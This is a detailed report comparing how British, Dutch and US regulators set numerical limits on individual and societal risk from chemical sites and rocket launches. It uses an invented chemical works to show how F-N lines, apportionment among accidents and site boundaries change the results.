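British officials have tried to set limits for whole industries, without much success. For its 1991 study, the committee on transport calculated the risk per tonne of dangerous substances at Canvey and multiplied it by the tonnage handled across Britain. It called the result the "national scrutiny level", above which the risk merited special study. It could not decide whether any national level should count as intolerable.

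HSE faced the same problem with nuclear reactors. In the 1988 version, it had suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992, HSE thought it difficult or impossible to fix the maximum number of reactors, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and companies would propose new stations one at a time. It therefore decided to limit the risk of a major event at each plant and to keep the combined risk in mind.

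HSE compared a reactor accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people with accidents at Canvey. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the Canvey installations. If that chance is 1 in 5,000 per year, each reactor's share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 per year. The deaths are not quite comparable, because most deaths from a nuclear accident would be from cancers years later.

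The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now regulates nuclear sites. It puts the tolerability of risk at the centre of its own framework. ONR says this framework does not replace or contradict HSE's 2001 document.

### From one point to a line

HSE's criterion is a single point on the F-N graph, so it does not limit how often accidents may kill fewer than 50 people. The usual solution is a line through the point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so that the permitted frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is F = 0.01/N. It permits accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. HSE used this slope in its guidance to inspectors, on the grounds that past accidents supported it.

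A slope of −1 gives large accidents no extra weight. If an installation has only one possible accident and it lies exactly on the line, the expected deaths are 0.01 per year whether it kills 10 people or 1,000. A steeper line would require a more than tenfold drop in frequency for each tenfold rise in deaths. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, reported on two reviews that HSE had used to consider whether large accidents should get extra weight. One found little evidence that the public objects to accidents simply because they kill many people at once. People seemed more affected by dread, by what an accident implies about future dangers, and by the possibility that a company or the government was to blame. The other found some support for giving large accidents more weight in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against building that weight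 into the calculation.

The table compares the invented works with the line. Each figure is the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, in units of 10⁻⁴ per year.

| N | Limit (0.01/N) | Explosion alone | Chlorine alone | Ammonia alone | Whole works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | **2.1** |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | **2.1** |
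| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each of the three hazards on its own meets the limit at every number of deaths. The works as a whole exceeds it at 50 deaths, because the explosion and the chlorine release have a combined frequency of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year and the limit is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. It also exceeds the extended line at 60 deaths. The ammonia release does not affect either result, since it never kills more than 15 people. If a third of the explosions also burst the chlorine tank, the frequency of 100 or more deaths rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and the works exceeds the limit there too.

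The excess at 50 deaths is 5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the frequencies, so a small change in an assumption would remove it. The committee's 1991 line, which passes through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, would permit 50 or more deaths once in 500 years, and the works would pass easily.

The result also depends on the measure. After research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, HSE told its inspectors to prefer expected deaths per year. It calculated the upper boundary as 75,000, evidently in millionths of a death per year, or 0.075. This is the area under the line F = 0.01/N out to 1,000 deaths. The invented works has 0.0207 expected deaths per year, well below this boundary. It can fail one test and pass the other because expected deaths are a single total, in which spare room at 15 deaths or above 100 offsets the excess at 60. HSE meant the figure as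 a rough indication to help an inspector decide how detailed an assessment to ask for, and warned of considerable uncertainty in its inputs.

### Sites above the limit

Operators of the larger sites must tell HSE how likely major accidents are and how many people they could affect. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk at all the sites covered by the major accident regulations. According to O'Donnell, about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion of 50 people once in 5,000 years. He described the 50 people as those an accident could harm, whereas the limit in HSE's 2001 document refers to deaths, so fewer sites may exceed the published limit.

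On paper, an operator that finds its overall risk intolerable must suspend the activity or add safety measures, according to Rushton. An intolerable result should never appear in a safety report, because the operator should already have dealt with it.

HSE's later guidance to inspectors was much milder about societal risk. Its diagram for individual risk had an "intolerable" region, but the top region of its societal risk diagram was labelled "highly uncomfortable". HSE's stated policy was not to enforce reductions where the only problem was societal risk. It said operators should voluntarily adopt measures of low or reasonable cost, and could make larger reductions when they replaced old plant with something safer at the end of its life.

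For the invented works, the chlorine equipment would cut the frequency of 50 or more deaths from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the limit at 50 deaths and just below it at 60. Under Rushton's account, the operator would have to buy the equipment, or do something equally effective, almost regardless of cost. Under the later policy, HSE would not force the operator to act on the societal figure. The operator would only need to consider the equipment if its cost was reasonable. The individual risk is in the tolerable region, so the ordinary ALARP duty would still apply.

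This leniency is understandable, because HSE's upper limit applies to existing sites, often with homes around them, and closing many of them based on uncertain estimates would be drastic. But the leniency meant that the societal criterion worked more as a signal for closer attention than as a limit.

HSE is stricter about new buildings near hazardous sites, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little. When a local authority asks about a housing development, HSE advises against any significant development where the individual risk is above 10 in a million per year, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development, the number of people, and how vulnerable they are. For developments with many highly susceptible people, it used 1 in 3 million as the lower boundary.

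These planning figures measure the chance of a "dangerous dose" of gas, heat or blast, which would severely distress or injure most people and could kill the more vulnerable. They are therefore not directly comparable with the limits on the risk of death. At the house near the invented works, the risk of death is 9.9 in a million, so the risk of a dangerous dose would probably be above 10 in a million. HSE would then advise against building a new estate there, although it would regard the present resident's risk as tolerable.

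Planning advice handles societal risk only indirectly. A shopper in a supermarket near a hazardous plant faces little individual risk, because they are there for only an hour, but an accident could kill many people at once. HSE therefore counted 100 people in a shop, or 25 in a hotel, as equivalent to ten houses. O'Donnell pointed out that the advice on a new development does not consider how many people already live nearby. Each development adds little to the total, so a town can grow towards a plant through many small decisions that all look acceptable.

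HSE tried to close this gap after a public consultation in 2007. It ran trials with three local authorities around seven major hazard sites, and planned to start using societal risk in planning advice and accident prevention in 2010 or 2011. O'Donnell noted that Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. One proposal was to divide the F-N graph with three comparison lines into four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable".

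HSE has since withdrawn the guidance to inspectors that contained the policy on enforcement and the figures for expected deaths. It states that the principles of its framework "have not altered" and that it still relies on them, although it does not offer them to companies as guidance on what they must do. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and preparing to republish the framework as web pages without changing the principles (HSE, 2025).

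## The Dutch limits and their change in 2024

The Dutch limits are numerically far stricter than the British ones, but only the limit on individual risk is binding. It bars homes where a hazardous site gives a person more than a 1 in a million chance of death per year, a hundredth of HSE's limit for members of the public. The Dutch criterion line for societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is also far below the British one, but local authorities may let a site exceed it if they can justify doing so. Since 2024, national law has no longer required an F-N curve.

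*Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) traces both figures to a dispute over LPG. Ale worked on the policy from its early years. After the oil crisis of 1973, companies wanted to bring large amounts of the gas into Dutch ports, and a government committee had to work out a policy for landing, moving and selling it. The committee began by comparing the safety of the alternatives, including doing nothing. If it had looked only at safety, it might never have approved anything, so to approve an option it had to accept some remaining risk. Its chairman asked whether the search for safer options could stop somewhere, and this led to limits on individual and societal risk, which the government sent to parliament in 1984.

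The government extended the approach to other hazards in *Premises for Risk Management*, presented to parliament in 1989 after a preliminary version a few years earlier. Officials knew hardly anything about the actual risks outside the chemical industry, so they put off binding rules until they understood the consequences better. Applying the limits to LPG stations had already proved expensive. About 800 stations had unacceptable risks, and the money ran out after 204 had been dealt with. The rest had to wait for an inventory that the government drew up only after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed more than twenty people.

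### The contour around a site

Authorities apply the limit on individual risk using contours that the Dutch software draws around a site. According to Jongejan's Delft doctoral thesis, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), a 2004 decree made the limit legally binding. Authorities then had to refuse permission for any new building, or any change to a plant, that would put houses, schools or hospitals inside the contour for 1 in a million per year.

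The decree also covered existing buildings. Gemeente Oude IJsselstreek (2009), a municipality, noted in a policy memo that it had no discretion and that no vulnerable building could remain inside such a contour by 2010. However, the decree counted houses as vulnerable only where there were more than two per hectare. A lone cottage next to a tank could therefore fall outside the strict rule, although only a limit on individual risk can protect its occupant.

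The 2024 reform kept the limit. According to *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a guide by the law firm Stibbe, municipalities must observe it for vulnerable buildings and for a new category of highly vulnerable ones, such as primary schools, hospitals and nursing homes, whose occupants cannot get to safety in time. They may depart from it only under conditions set by law. The same figure of 1 in a million applies to "somewhat vulnerable" buildings, such as sports halls, but as a standard value that municipalities can set aside more easily. The limit does not protect people who work at the site.

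The risk at the house near the invented works is about ten times this limit. Each of the three hazards exceeds the limit by itself, so removing the chlorine would not be enough to comply. If the house is part of an ordinary street, Dutch authorities could not grant a permit for the works in its present form.

The figure of 1 in a million arose rather accidentally. Jongejan recounts that two cancer researchers needed a measure of negligible risk and proposed 1 in 10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later chose 1 in a million, and the number spread through American safety rules and then to other countries. One in a million is about 1% of the yearly death rate in the age group least likely to die.

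### Several sources at once

The contour covers the risk from only one site, so people who live near several sites may face a higher total risk. Early Dutch policy capped a person's risk from all sources together at ten times the maximum for one source, according to Kleinjans, Ale and à Campo (2016) in *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken*, a study for the ministry. With a maximum of 1 in a million per year, the cap would be 1 in 100,000 per year. Guinée, van der Zandt and van Leeuwen also list cumulative risk separately in their table of the policy's limits in *Risicobeleid als basis voor normstelling in Nederland*, a 1993 article by ministry staff. They write that the policy set a "negligible" level at 1% of the maximum, partly because people are exposed to several substances at once.

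The present limit counts only deaths caused by the activity under assessment, so it doesn't cap the total from all sources. Kleinjans and colleagues found that officials had debated cumulative risk for thirty years without agreeing on a definition, partly because the effects depend heavily on location. A research programme in 1993 produced many maps of places where different kinds of pollution or danger overlapped, but it also showed how many factors were involved.

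Even within one company, authorities do not always add up all the risks. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials from a national network of safety specialists, explains that authorities determine individual risk separately for each activity or installation. They add up the risk from all the installations only at sites under the European Union's Seveso directive on major accidents. The invented works would probably be such a site, so its explosion, chlorine and ammonia risks would count together. A smaller company with two separate dangerous activities could meet the limit for each and still exceed it in total.

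The early policy also aimed to express very different risks in the same terms and apply the same kind of limit to all of them. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), a committee of the Health Council of the Netherlands, which gives the government scientific advice, argued against treating dissimilar risks alike. It thought strict numerical standards were one option for routine problems, but were less suitable the further a risk reached in space and time, the less scientists knew about it, and the more the activity mattered to society. For large problems of this kind, such as climate change, it wanted the affected parties to discuss the benefits and the fairness of the risk before the government decided.

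The figures still differ between hazards. The Government of the Netherlands gives a maximum individual risk of death of 1 in 125,000 per year from food poisoning, eight times the limit for hazardous sites, and 1 in 500,000 from natural disasters such as earthquakes, twice that limit.

### The line for group risk

Dutch group risk counts only accidents that kill at least ten people. The official line is F = 10⁻³/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18*, a 2024 guide by the province of South Holland for local officials, gives the line's main points. Accidents with 10 or more deaths may happen once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and those with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted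 frequency falls a hundredfold, which is a slope of −2 on logarithmic axes, compared with −1 for the usual British line.

The steeper slope gives large accidents much more weight. Suppose a site has only one possible accident, which lies exactly on the line. If the accident kills 10 people, the line allows 10 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year. If it kills 1,000, the line allows 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times fewer. On the British line, the figure is 0.01 in both cases.

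| Deaths (N) | British line (0.01/N) | Dutch line (0.001/N²) | Invented works | Works compared with Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 51 times |
| 15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 115 times |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 756 times |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 900 times |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | – |

The Dutch line is 100 times lower than the British one at 10 deaths and 10,000 times lower at 1,000. The invented works exceeds the British limit by 5% at 50 deaths and the Dutch line by a factor of 900 at 100 deaths. Each of its hazards meets the British limit on its own, and only their total exceeds it. The total matters less under the Dutch line because each hazard exceeds that line on its own, the ammonia by a factor of 68, the explosion by 432 and the chlorine by 900.

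This is partly because the invented works is unusually dangerous, but the line is demanding for ordinary sites too. Under the Dutch standard frequencies, a tank of pressurised gas loses its whole contents, at once or within ten minutes, about once in a million years. If more than a tenth of those releases killed 100 people, the tank alone would exceed the line. An operator can do little to change a standard frequency, so the practical way to stay below the line is often to keep crowds away from the tank.

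According to Ale, the drafters of the policy added the extra weight because they had observed that people judge major accidents much more by their size than by their probability. One of the reviews that HSE used has since cast doubt on this view of public attitudes. The Dutch state also did not apply the extra weight consistently. Jongejan points out that its cost-benefit studies for flood defences give every death the same weight, even though a flood can kill far more people than an accident at a chemical works.

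Jongejan writes that officials first developed the formula for LPG filling stations and later applied it to all Seveso sites, although these vary greatly in type and size. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) reviewed practice in several European countries and saw a consensus forming around 1 in a million per year for individual risk and a societal risk line with the same slope and starting point as the Dutch one. British practice does not fit this pattern.

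Roads, railways, waterways and pipelines have their own line, F = 10⁻²/N² for each kilometre of route. This is ten times more lenient than the line for chemical works, and because it applies to each kilometre separately, the difference grows with the length of the route. A ten-kilometre route that lies exactly on the line all the way could have an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, a hundred times as often as a chemical works on its own line.

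The early policy documents presented the group risk figures as limits, like those for individual risk. In 1993 the environment minister redefined the group risk line as an *oriëntatiewaarde*, or orientation value, which authorities consider when they judge whether a development is acceptable. A municipality that exceeds it has to explain why and what it has done to reduce the risk, but it can still go ahead. At the invented works, the house inside the contour would block the permit, but the group risk curve, at 900 times the line, would only have to be justified.

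### Why the two countries differ

Dutch and British regulators use similar calculations and share one threshold, 1 in a million per year, but use it for opposite purposes. HSE does not usually ask for further reductions when the risk is below that level, whereas Dutch authorities must keep homes and hazardous sites apart where the risk is above it. In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, which compares the two countries, Ale (2005) warned that criteria with the same number do not necessarily mean the same thing, because they come from different legal and historical settings.

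In Britain, the upper limit is mainly a backstop to good practice and the ALARP duty, whereas the Dutch approach grew out of permits and distances. Ale traces it to 1810, when Napoleon decreed that businesses needed a licence and that the most dangerous kinds had to be far enough from houses that an accident would not damage them. Three years earlier, a barge loaded with gunpowder had exploded in Leiden and killed 151 people. A rule about distance needs a definite boundary, and the 1-in-a-million risk contour provides one. The committee on LPG also wanted a point at which the search for safer options could stop, which HSE's upper limit was never meant to provide.

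Despite these differences, Ale was surprised to find in 2005 that land use and levels of risk around sites were very similar in the two countries. Several features of the systems may help explain this. HSE's boundaries for advice on new housing are much closer to the Dutch limit than to its own upper limit for the public. In the Netherlands, the group risk line is not binding, some buildings have only a standard value, and existing problems took decades to clear up.

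Ale's comparison, though, came a year after the Dutch limit gained legal force and before the 2010 deadline for existing buildings, so it can't show what the binding limit eventually achieved.

### Focus areas instead of a curve

The Environment and Planning Act came into force on 1 January 2024 and merged the Dutch rules on planning and the environment. Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but they now do so mainly through the focus area (*aandachtsgebied*). This is the area around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people inside a building without extra measures.

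There are three kinds of focus area, one for each way in which an accident can kill people indoors. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving gives their boundaries:

- A fire focus area covers places where a burning pool or jet could produce more than 10 kilowatts of heat per square metre.
- An explosion focus area covers places where the blast could exceed 10 kilopascals, or where the heat of a fireball could exceed 35 kilowatts per square metre.
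- A toxic cloud focus area covers places where people could die indoors after at most 30 minutes of exposure. For planning purposes it ends 1.5 kilometres from the source.

For many common activities, the law fixes the distance. Stibbe gives the example of a gas tank of up to 50 cubic metres, whose explosion focus area extends 160 metres from the tank and its filling point. The area exists as soon as the activity starts, without the municipality having to designate it. The municipality can comply most easily by allowing no vulnerable buildings inside the area. If it does allow them, it must ensure there are protective measures, such as a channel that catches burning liquid before it reaches a building. In fire and explosion areas, it can also impose stricter rules on new construction, for example on fire resistance and escape routes.

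The government made the change because officials and residents had found the old measure hard to use. An evaluation concluded that the F-N curve did not match how they thought about risk. *Calculating focus areas for environmental safety*, by Witteveen+Bos, the consultancy that mapped the areas around roughly 500 companies for the ministry, calls group risk "abstract and difficult to understand". It adds that planners considered group risk only in the final phase, when it was too late to move a building or change a design cheaply. Planners can consult an area on a public map from the start. The firm had an interest in presenting the reform well, but the local officials' network described the same problem in its own briefing.

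Focus areas are clear, but they hardly take frequency into account. According to the network's briefing, the worst accident more frequent than once in a billion years determines the boundary, and officials were still discussing whether to raise this cut-off to once in 100 million years. An accident expected once in 10,000 years and one expected once in 10 million years can therefore produce the same area. If the operator of the invented works bought equipment that halved the frequency of chlorine releases, the F-N curve would fall but the toxic cloud area would stay the same size. Like the capability thresholds of AI developers, a focus area is closer to a hazard than to a risk. The three areas also don't combine into a single figure.

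The fire service's centre of expertise on major hazard sites raised more practical objections in a 2020 fact sheet, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. The areas are meant to protect people indoors, so someone at a festival or on a sports field, with no walls against heat or gas, could die outside the boundary. A working group wrote a manual for such places, but it has no legal status. The 1.5-kilometre cut-off is also a policy choice that ignores how far a cloud could spread. It applies only to planning, however, and a company applying for a permit must still calculate the full distance.

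The Netherlands still uses risk calculations. Permit applications must show the distances at which individual risk falls to 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million per year. An authority may also calculate a company's group risk with the prescribed software, or ask the company to do so. The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management states that the results are still used in decisions on permits and plans. However, a municipality does not have to consider group risk within an area it has designated for clustering dangerous activities.

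### What South Holland kept

South Holland, the province that contains the Rotterdam port and its chemical industry, has kept the calculated curve in its own rules. A provincial regulation requires extra justification wherever group risk in a focus area exceeds the orientation value. The province's guide gives local officials a flow chart for judging whether a new development might cause this, based on factors such as how many people it would add. If it might, they must have the group risk calculated. The result is the exceedance factor, the largest ratio of the curve to the orientation value, which would be 900 for the invented works.

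Above a factor of 1, a municipality has to consider whether it could build outside the focus area, whether another design would lower the group risk, and whether the company could reduce the danger at the source. The province wants calculations to support these choices wherever possible. It also wants the municipality to consider the regional emergency services' advice and describe the remaining risk, so that it is clear what the municipality has accepted. Where group risk already exceeds the line, the aim is for it to fall, or at least not to rise.

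The province reviews the plans and may respond if a municipality has left out a source of risk, used the wrong calculation method or ignored a safer design without good reason. Even so, the line is not binding in South Holland either, because the regulation only requires municipalities to consider these points and leaves them free to decide whether to build and which measures to take.

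## One limit for the total, or a share for each hazard

The British and Dutch limits apply to a site's total risk, but engineers make most of their decisions about one accident at a time. For example, they decide whether a particular tank needs another shut-off valve, or how reliable an alarm must be, often without a calculation for the whole site. They therefore need a limit for each accident, which they get by dividing the total limit into shares. This is called apportionment.

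### Why the site's limit is too lenient for one accident

Chemical companies often use such a limit, known as a target frequency, in a method called layer of protection analysis. For one accident, the analyst estimates how often the first fault occurs and multiplies this by each safeguard's probability of failure. If the result is above the target, the company adds a safeguard reliable enough to bring it down to the target.

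Suppose that a tank at an existing site starts to overfill once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and one spill in ten catches fire and kills two people. The accident's frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ per year. On the British line, F = 0.01/N, the limit for two or more deaths is 5 × 10⁻³ per year, but that limit covers every accident at the site that could kill that many people. The overfilling alone accounts for a fifth of it, so an engineer can't conclude that the tank needs nothing more just because its own frequency is below the limit.

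Stanley and colleagues propose much lower targets for single accidents. For an existing site, they start in the middle of the tolerable region, at a tenth of the upper limit. For a new site, they start at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, at a hundredth of the upper limit. In both cases they divide by ten to leave room for the site's other accidents, which gives targets of a hundredth of the upper limit for an existing site and a thousandth for a new one.

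| Deaths | Upper limit for the whole site, per year | Target for one accident, existing site | Target for one accident, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Under these targets, the tank at the existing works needs an automatic cut-off that fails no more than once in every 20 times it is needed, compared with once in 200 at a new works. Stanley and colleagues set a laxer target for existing sites because old equipment may be very expensive to upgrade to the stricter one, and the operator must still show that the remaining risk is ALARP.

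Companies choose their own targets, and Stanley and colleagues found that targets at similar sites sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. Some of the differences came from errors. One company reasoned that an individual risk limit of 10⁻⁵ per year implied a limit of 10⁻⁶ for an accident affecting ten people, but one person's limit does not depend on how many others are in danger. A target that is too lenient leaves a process under-protected, and one that is too strict can force a company to buy a very reliable shutdown system it does not need.

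Individual risk is harder to divide, because an accident uses up a different amount of each person's limit. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. If 30 operators and eight technicians share the work, an operator has a 20% chance of being killed in it and a technician a 50% chance. The operators may still have the higher total risk, because they are exposed to more of the site's other accidents. For workers, Stanley and colleagues suggest targets of 10⁻⁵ per year for one accident at an existing site and 10⁻⁶ for companies that aim for the broadly acceptable level. They don't divide the second target by ten, so ten accidents that each meet it could add up to 10⁻⁵.

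### What each way of dividing wastes or lets through

The division by ten assumes that a site has about ten accidents of similar size. Nicholls and Smith apply the same assumption to expected deaths. They put the upper limit at 10⁻² per year for a whole site and 10⁻³ for one accident. Their broadly acceptable level is 10⁻⁴ for a whole site and 10⁻⁵ for one accident. They warn that the assumption may not suit every site.

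It is a poor fit for the invented works, which has three possible accidents. The table shows how often each accident would be allowed to happen under four ways of using the line F = 0.01/N, in units of 10⁻⁴ per year. In the column for hazard types, explosions get half of the limit and toxic gases the other half, so the chlorine and ammonia releases must share the toxic-gas half.

| | Frequency now | Whole limit for each accident | Half for each hazard type | A third for each accident | A tenth for each accident |
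|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion (60 deaths) | 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Chlorine (100 deaths) | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ammonia (15 deaths) | 3.0 | 6.67 | 2.83 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Whole works, 60 or more deaths | 2.1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Percentage of the site's limit at 60 deaths | 126% | 160% | 80% | 53% | 16% |

If the operator applied the whole limit to each accident, the works could exceed its limit by 60%. The allocations in the other columns all keep the works within the limit but leave some of it unused. With equal thirds, almost half the limit is unused at 60 deaths, largely because the ammonia release gets a share even though it never kills more than 15 people.

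The waste matters because it rules out cheap solutions. The equipment that halves the frequency of chlorine releases would bring the works as a whole just within the limit. If each hazard were allowed a third of that limit, chlorine would still exceed its share, and the operator would also have to reduce the risks from the explosion and the ammonia release. A limit on the total lets the operator reduce risk wherever it costs least.

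A fixed fraction has the opposite problem at a large site, where it can allow too much total risk. If each accident may use a tenth of the upper limit and the site has thirty possible accidents that would each kill ten people, the total can reach three times the limit. The lower targets of Stanley and colleagues prevent this, since it would take a hundred such accidents to reach the upper limit, but they leave even more of the limit unused at small sites.

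The result also depends on what the analyst counts as one accident. If the analyst lists a large leak and a small leak as separate accidents, each gets its own tenth of the limit, and splitting the leaks further could make almost any tank pass. Nicholls and Smith therefore require an analyst who uses one accident to represent several to scale up its frequency before comparing it with a limit for the site.

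Dividing the line is so strict because frequency times deaths is 0.01 at every point on it. If each accident stays within its share, the products add up to at most 0.01 expected deaths per year. Any site with a total that low lies below the line everywhere, because accidents that kill at least N people contribute at least N × F(N) to the total. But a site can also lie below the line with many more expected deaths, up to HSE's boundary of 0.075. The limit of 0.01 that Nicholls and Smith use for a whole site is therefore much stricter than the line they derive it from. The invented works has 0.0207 expected deaths per year, about twice their limit.

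### How three limits for rocket launches became one

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, has used both shares and a total. It limits expected casualties, which are calculated like expected deaths but include injuries, and its limits apply to each launch rather than each year. Until 2016 a rocket launch had a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties for each of three hazards, which were debris, toxic release and distant blast.

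According to the FAA's 2014 proposal, the agency adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ in 1999, at first only for debris. It then proposed the same limit for the combined risk from debris, toxic substances and blast, but commenters objected that this was too low. The agency agreed that assessing the total risk would be ideal, but it had no historical data to justify a higher combined limit. It also saw problems in adding the three estimates, because each relied on its own cautious assumptions and the three hazards injure people in different ways. In 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶.

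This allowed a total of 90 × 10⁻⁶, three times the original proposal, but only if the risk was spread evenly across the hazards. A launch with 31 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and nothing from the other hazards failed, while a launch with 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each hazard passed, despite having nearly three times the total risk.

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old figure, the Air Force moved to 100 × 10⁻⁶ per launch for the three hazards together, and NASA adopted the same total. The FAA's limits were now based on a standard that the Air Force had abandoned. They also hindered the government's policy of buying commercial flights, because some missions that NASA wanted to the International Space Station could not meet them. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a total of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch. It set a separate limit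 of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for returning spacecraft, covering debris and toxic release combined. No commenter opposed adding the hazards together.

The FAA wrote the limit with one significant figure, as 1 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 100 × 10⁻⁶, so a launch with an estimate of 149 × 10⁻⁶ would round down and pass. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this put the real limit about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. It gave the example of the Delta II rocket, which had failed nine times in 227 launches. Even with that long record, valid methods gave failure probabilities from below 2% to above 4% for its next mission. The probability for a new rocket is far less certain. After two successful flights, the standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure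 is at least twice that.

The estimates are uncertain, but that could equally justify rounding the other way. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have kept the effective maximum at 95 × 10⁻⁶. The agency rejected this limit because it also implied more precision than the estimates had.

Operators gained mainly by avoiding waivers, which are special permissions to exceed a limit. The FAA expected 38 fewer waiver requests from 2016 to 2025. Each request cost a company between $137,097 and $195,094 to prepare and the agency between $81,231 and $243,693 to review, for an expected total saving of $8.3 million to $16.7 million. The agency also expected fewer delayed launches but couldn't quantify this benefit. Operators still needed some waivers, as the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* shows.

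The reform made the arithmetic more sensible without making the rule stricter for launches, since any launch that met the three old limits had a total risk of at most 90 × 10⁻⁶ and so also meets the new one. Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted a looser limit of 1 × 10⁻³ because the government had allowed some of its own spacecraft to return at that level of risk. The agency refused because it thought a normal limit should be lower than the risk a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances.

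It also did not change the limits on individual risk. For expendable rockets, a person's risk of becoming a casualty could not exceed 1 in a million per launch from each of the three hazards, so the total could reach 3 in a million. For reusable vehicles, the limit was 1 in a million for the whole mission. ACTA pointed out the inconsistency, but the FAA considered it outside the scope of the rule.

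### Where the boundary is drawn

Even a limit on the total depends on what counts as one activity. Under the British definition, a company's units at one location are assessed together. Suppose the invented works sells its ammonia and chlorine tanks to another company and keeps the gas plant. The sale moves no equipment, so the neighbours are in the same danger as before.

| Owner | 15 or more deaths | 50 or more deaths | 60 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths |
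|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for one site | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| One company | 5.1 | **2.1** | **2.1** | 0.9 |
| Gas company | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Chlorine and ammonia company | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The figures are again in units of 10⁻⁴ per year. One company exceeds the limit at 50 and 60 deaths, but after the sale both companies meet it at every number of deaths.

Measuring expected deaths instead would not solve this. The three hazards together have 0.0207 expected deaths, which exceeds Nicholls and Smith's limit of 0.01. If a different company owned each hazard, the companies would have 0.0072, 0.0090 and 0.0045, and all would pass.

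A SpaceX mission in 2010 passed in a similar way. At the time, the launch and return of a spacecraft shared one debris limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶. The mission's total was 47 × 10⁻⁶, but the launch and the return were each below 30 × 10⁻⁶. According to the FAA's 2014 proposal, the agency treated them as two events and granted a waiver because the results of a health check in orbit would determine whether the spacecraft began its return. The 2016 reform made separate limits for each phase the general rule.

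Separate limits make some sense, because someone decides between the two phases whether the second goes ahead. The agency kept a single limit for suborbital flights, where the vehicle must come down within minutes. But separating the phases also left a gap. ACTA asked what happens if the health check fails and the spacecraft eventually falls out of orbit uncontrolled. The FAA answered that the law lets it license only deliberate returns, so this risk counts towards neither limit.

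### When the number of sites grows

A limit for each site also doesn't restrict the number of sites. About 1,400 British sites were subject to the major accident regulations when O'Donnell described HSE's estimates. If all of them were exactly at the limit for 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 per year, Britain would average 1,400 × 1/5,000 = 0.28 such accidents per year, or about one every three and a half years. Most sites are far below the limit, but it would not prevent the national total from doubling if the number of sites doubled.

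The American limit applies to each launch and has the same weakness. Ten launches a year at 1 × 10⁻⁴ would add up to 0.001 expected casualties per year, and 200 launches would add up to 0.02. The FAA plans to review the limit periodically and take the number of launches into account, but it has not set a limit on the annual total.

A good safety record helps little in such a review. If all 5,000 of the Air Force's launches had been at the limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch for one hazard, the expected total would have been 0.15 casualties, so a clean record was likely. At 100 × 10⁻⁶ per launch, the expected total would have been 0.5, and the chance of a clean record would still have been at least 50%.

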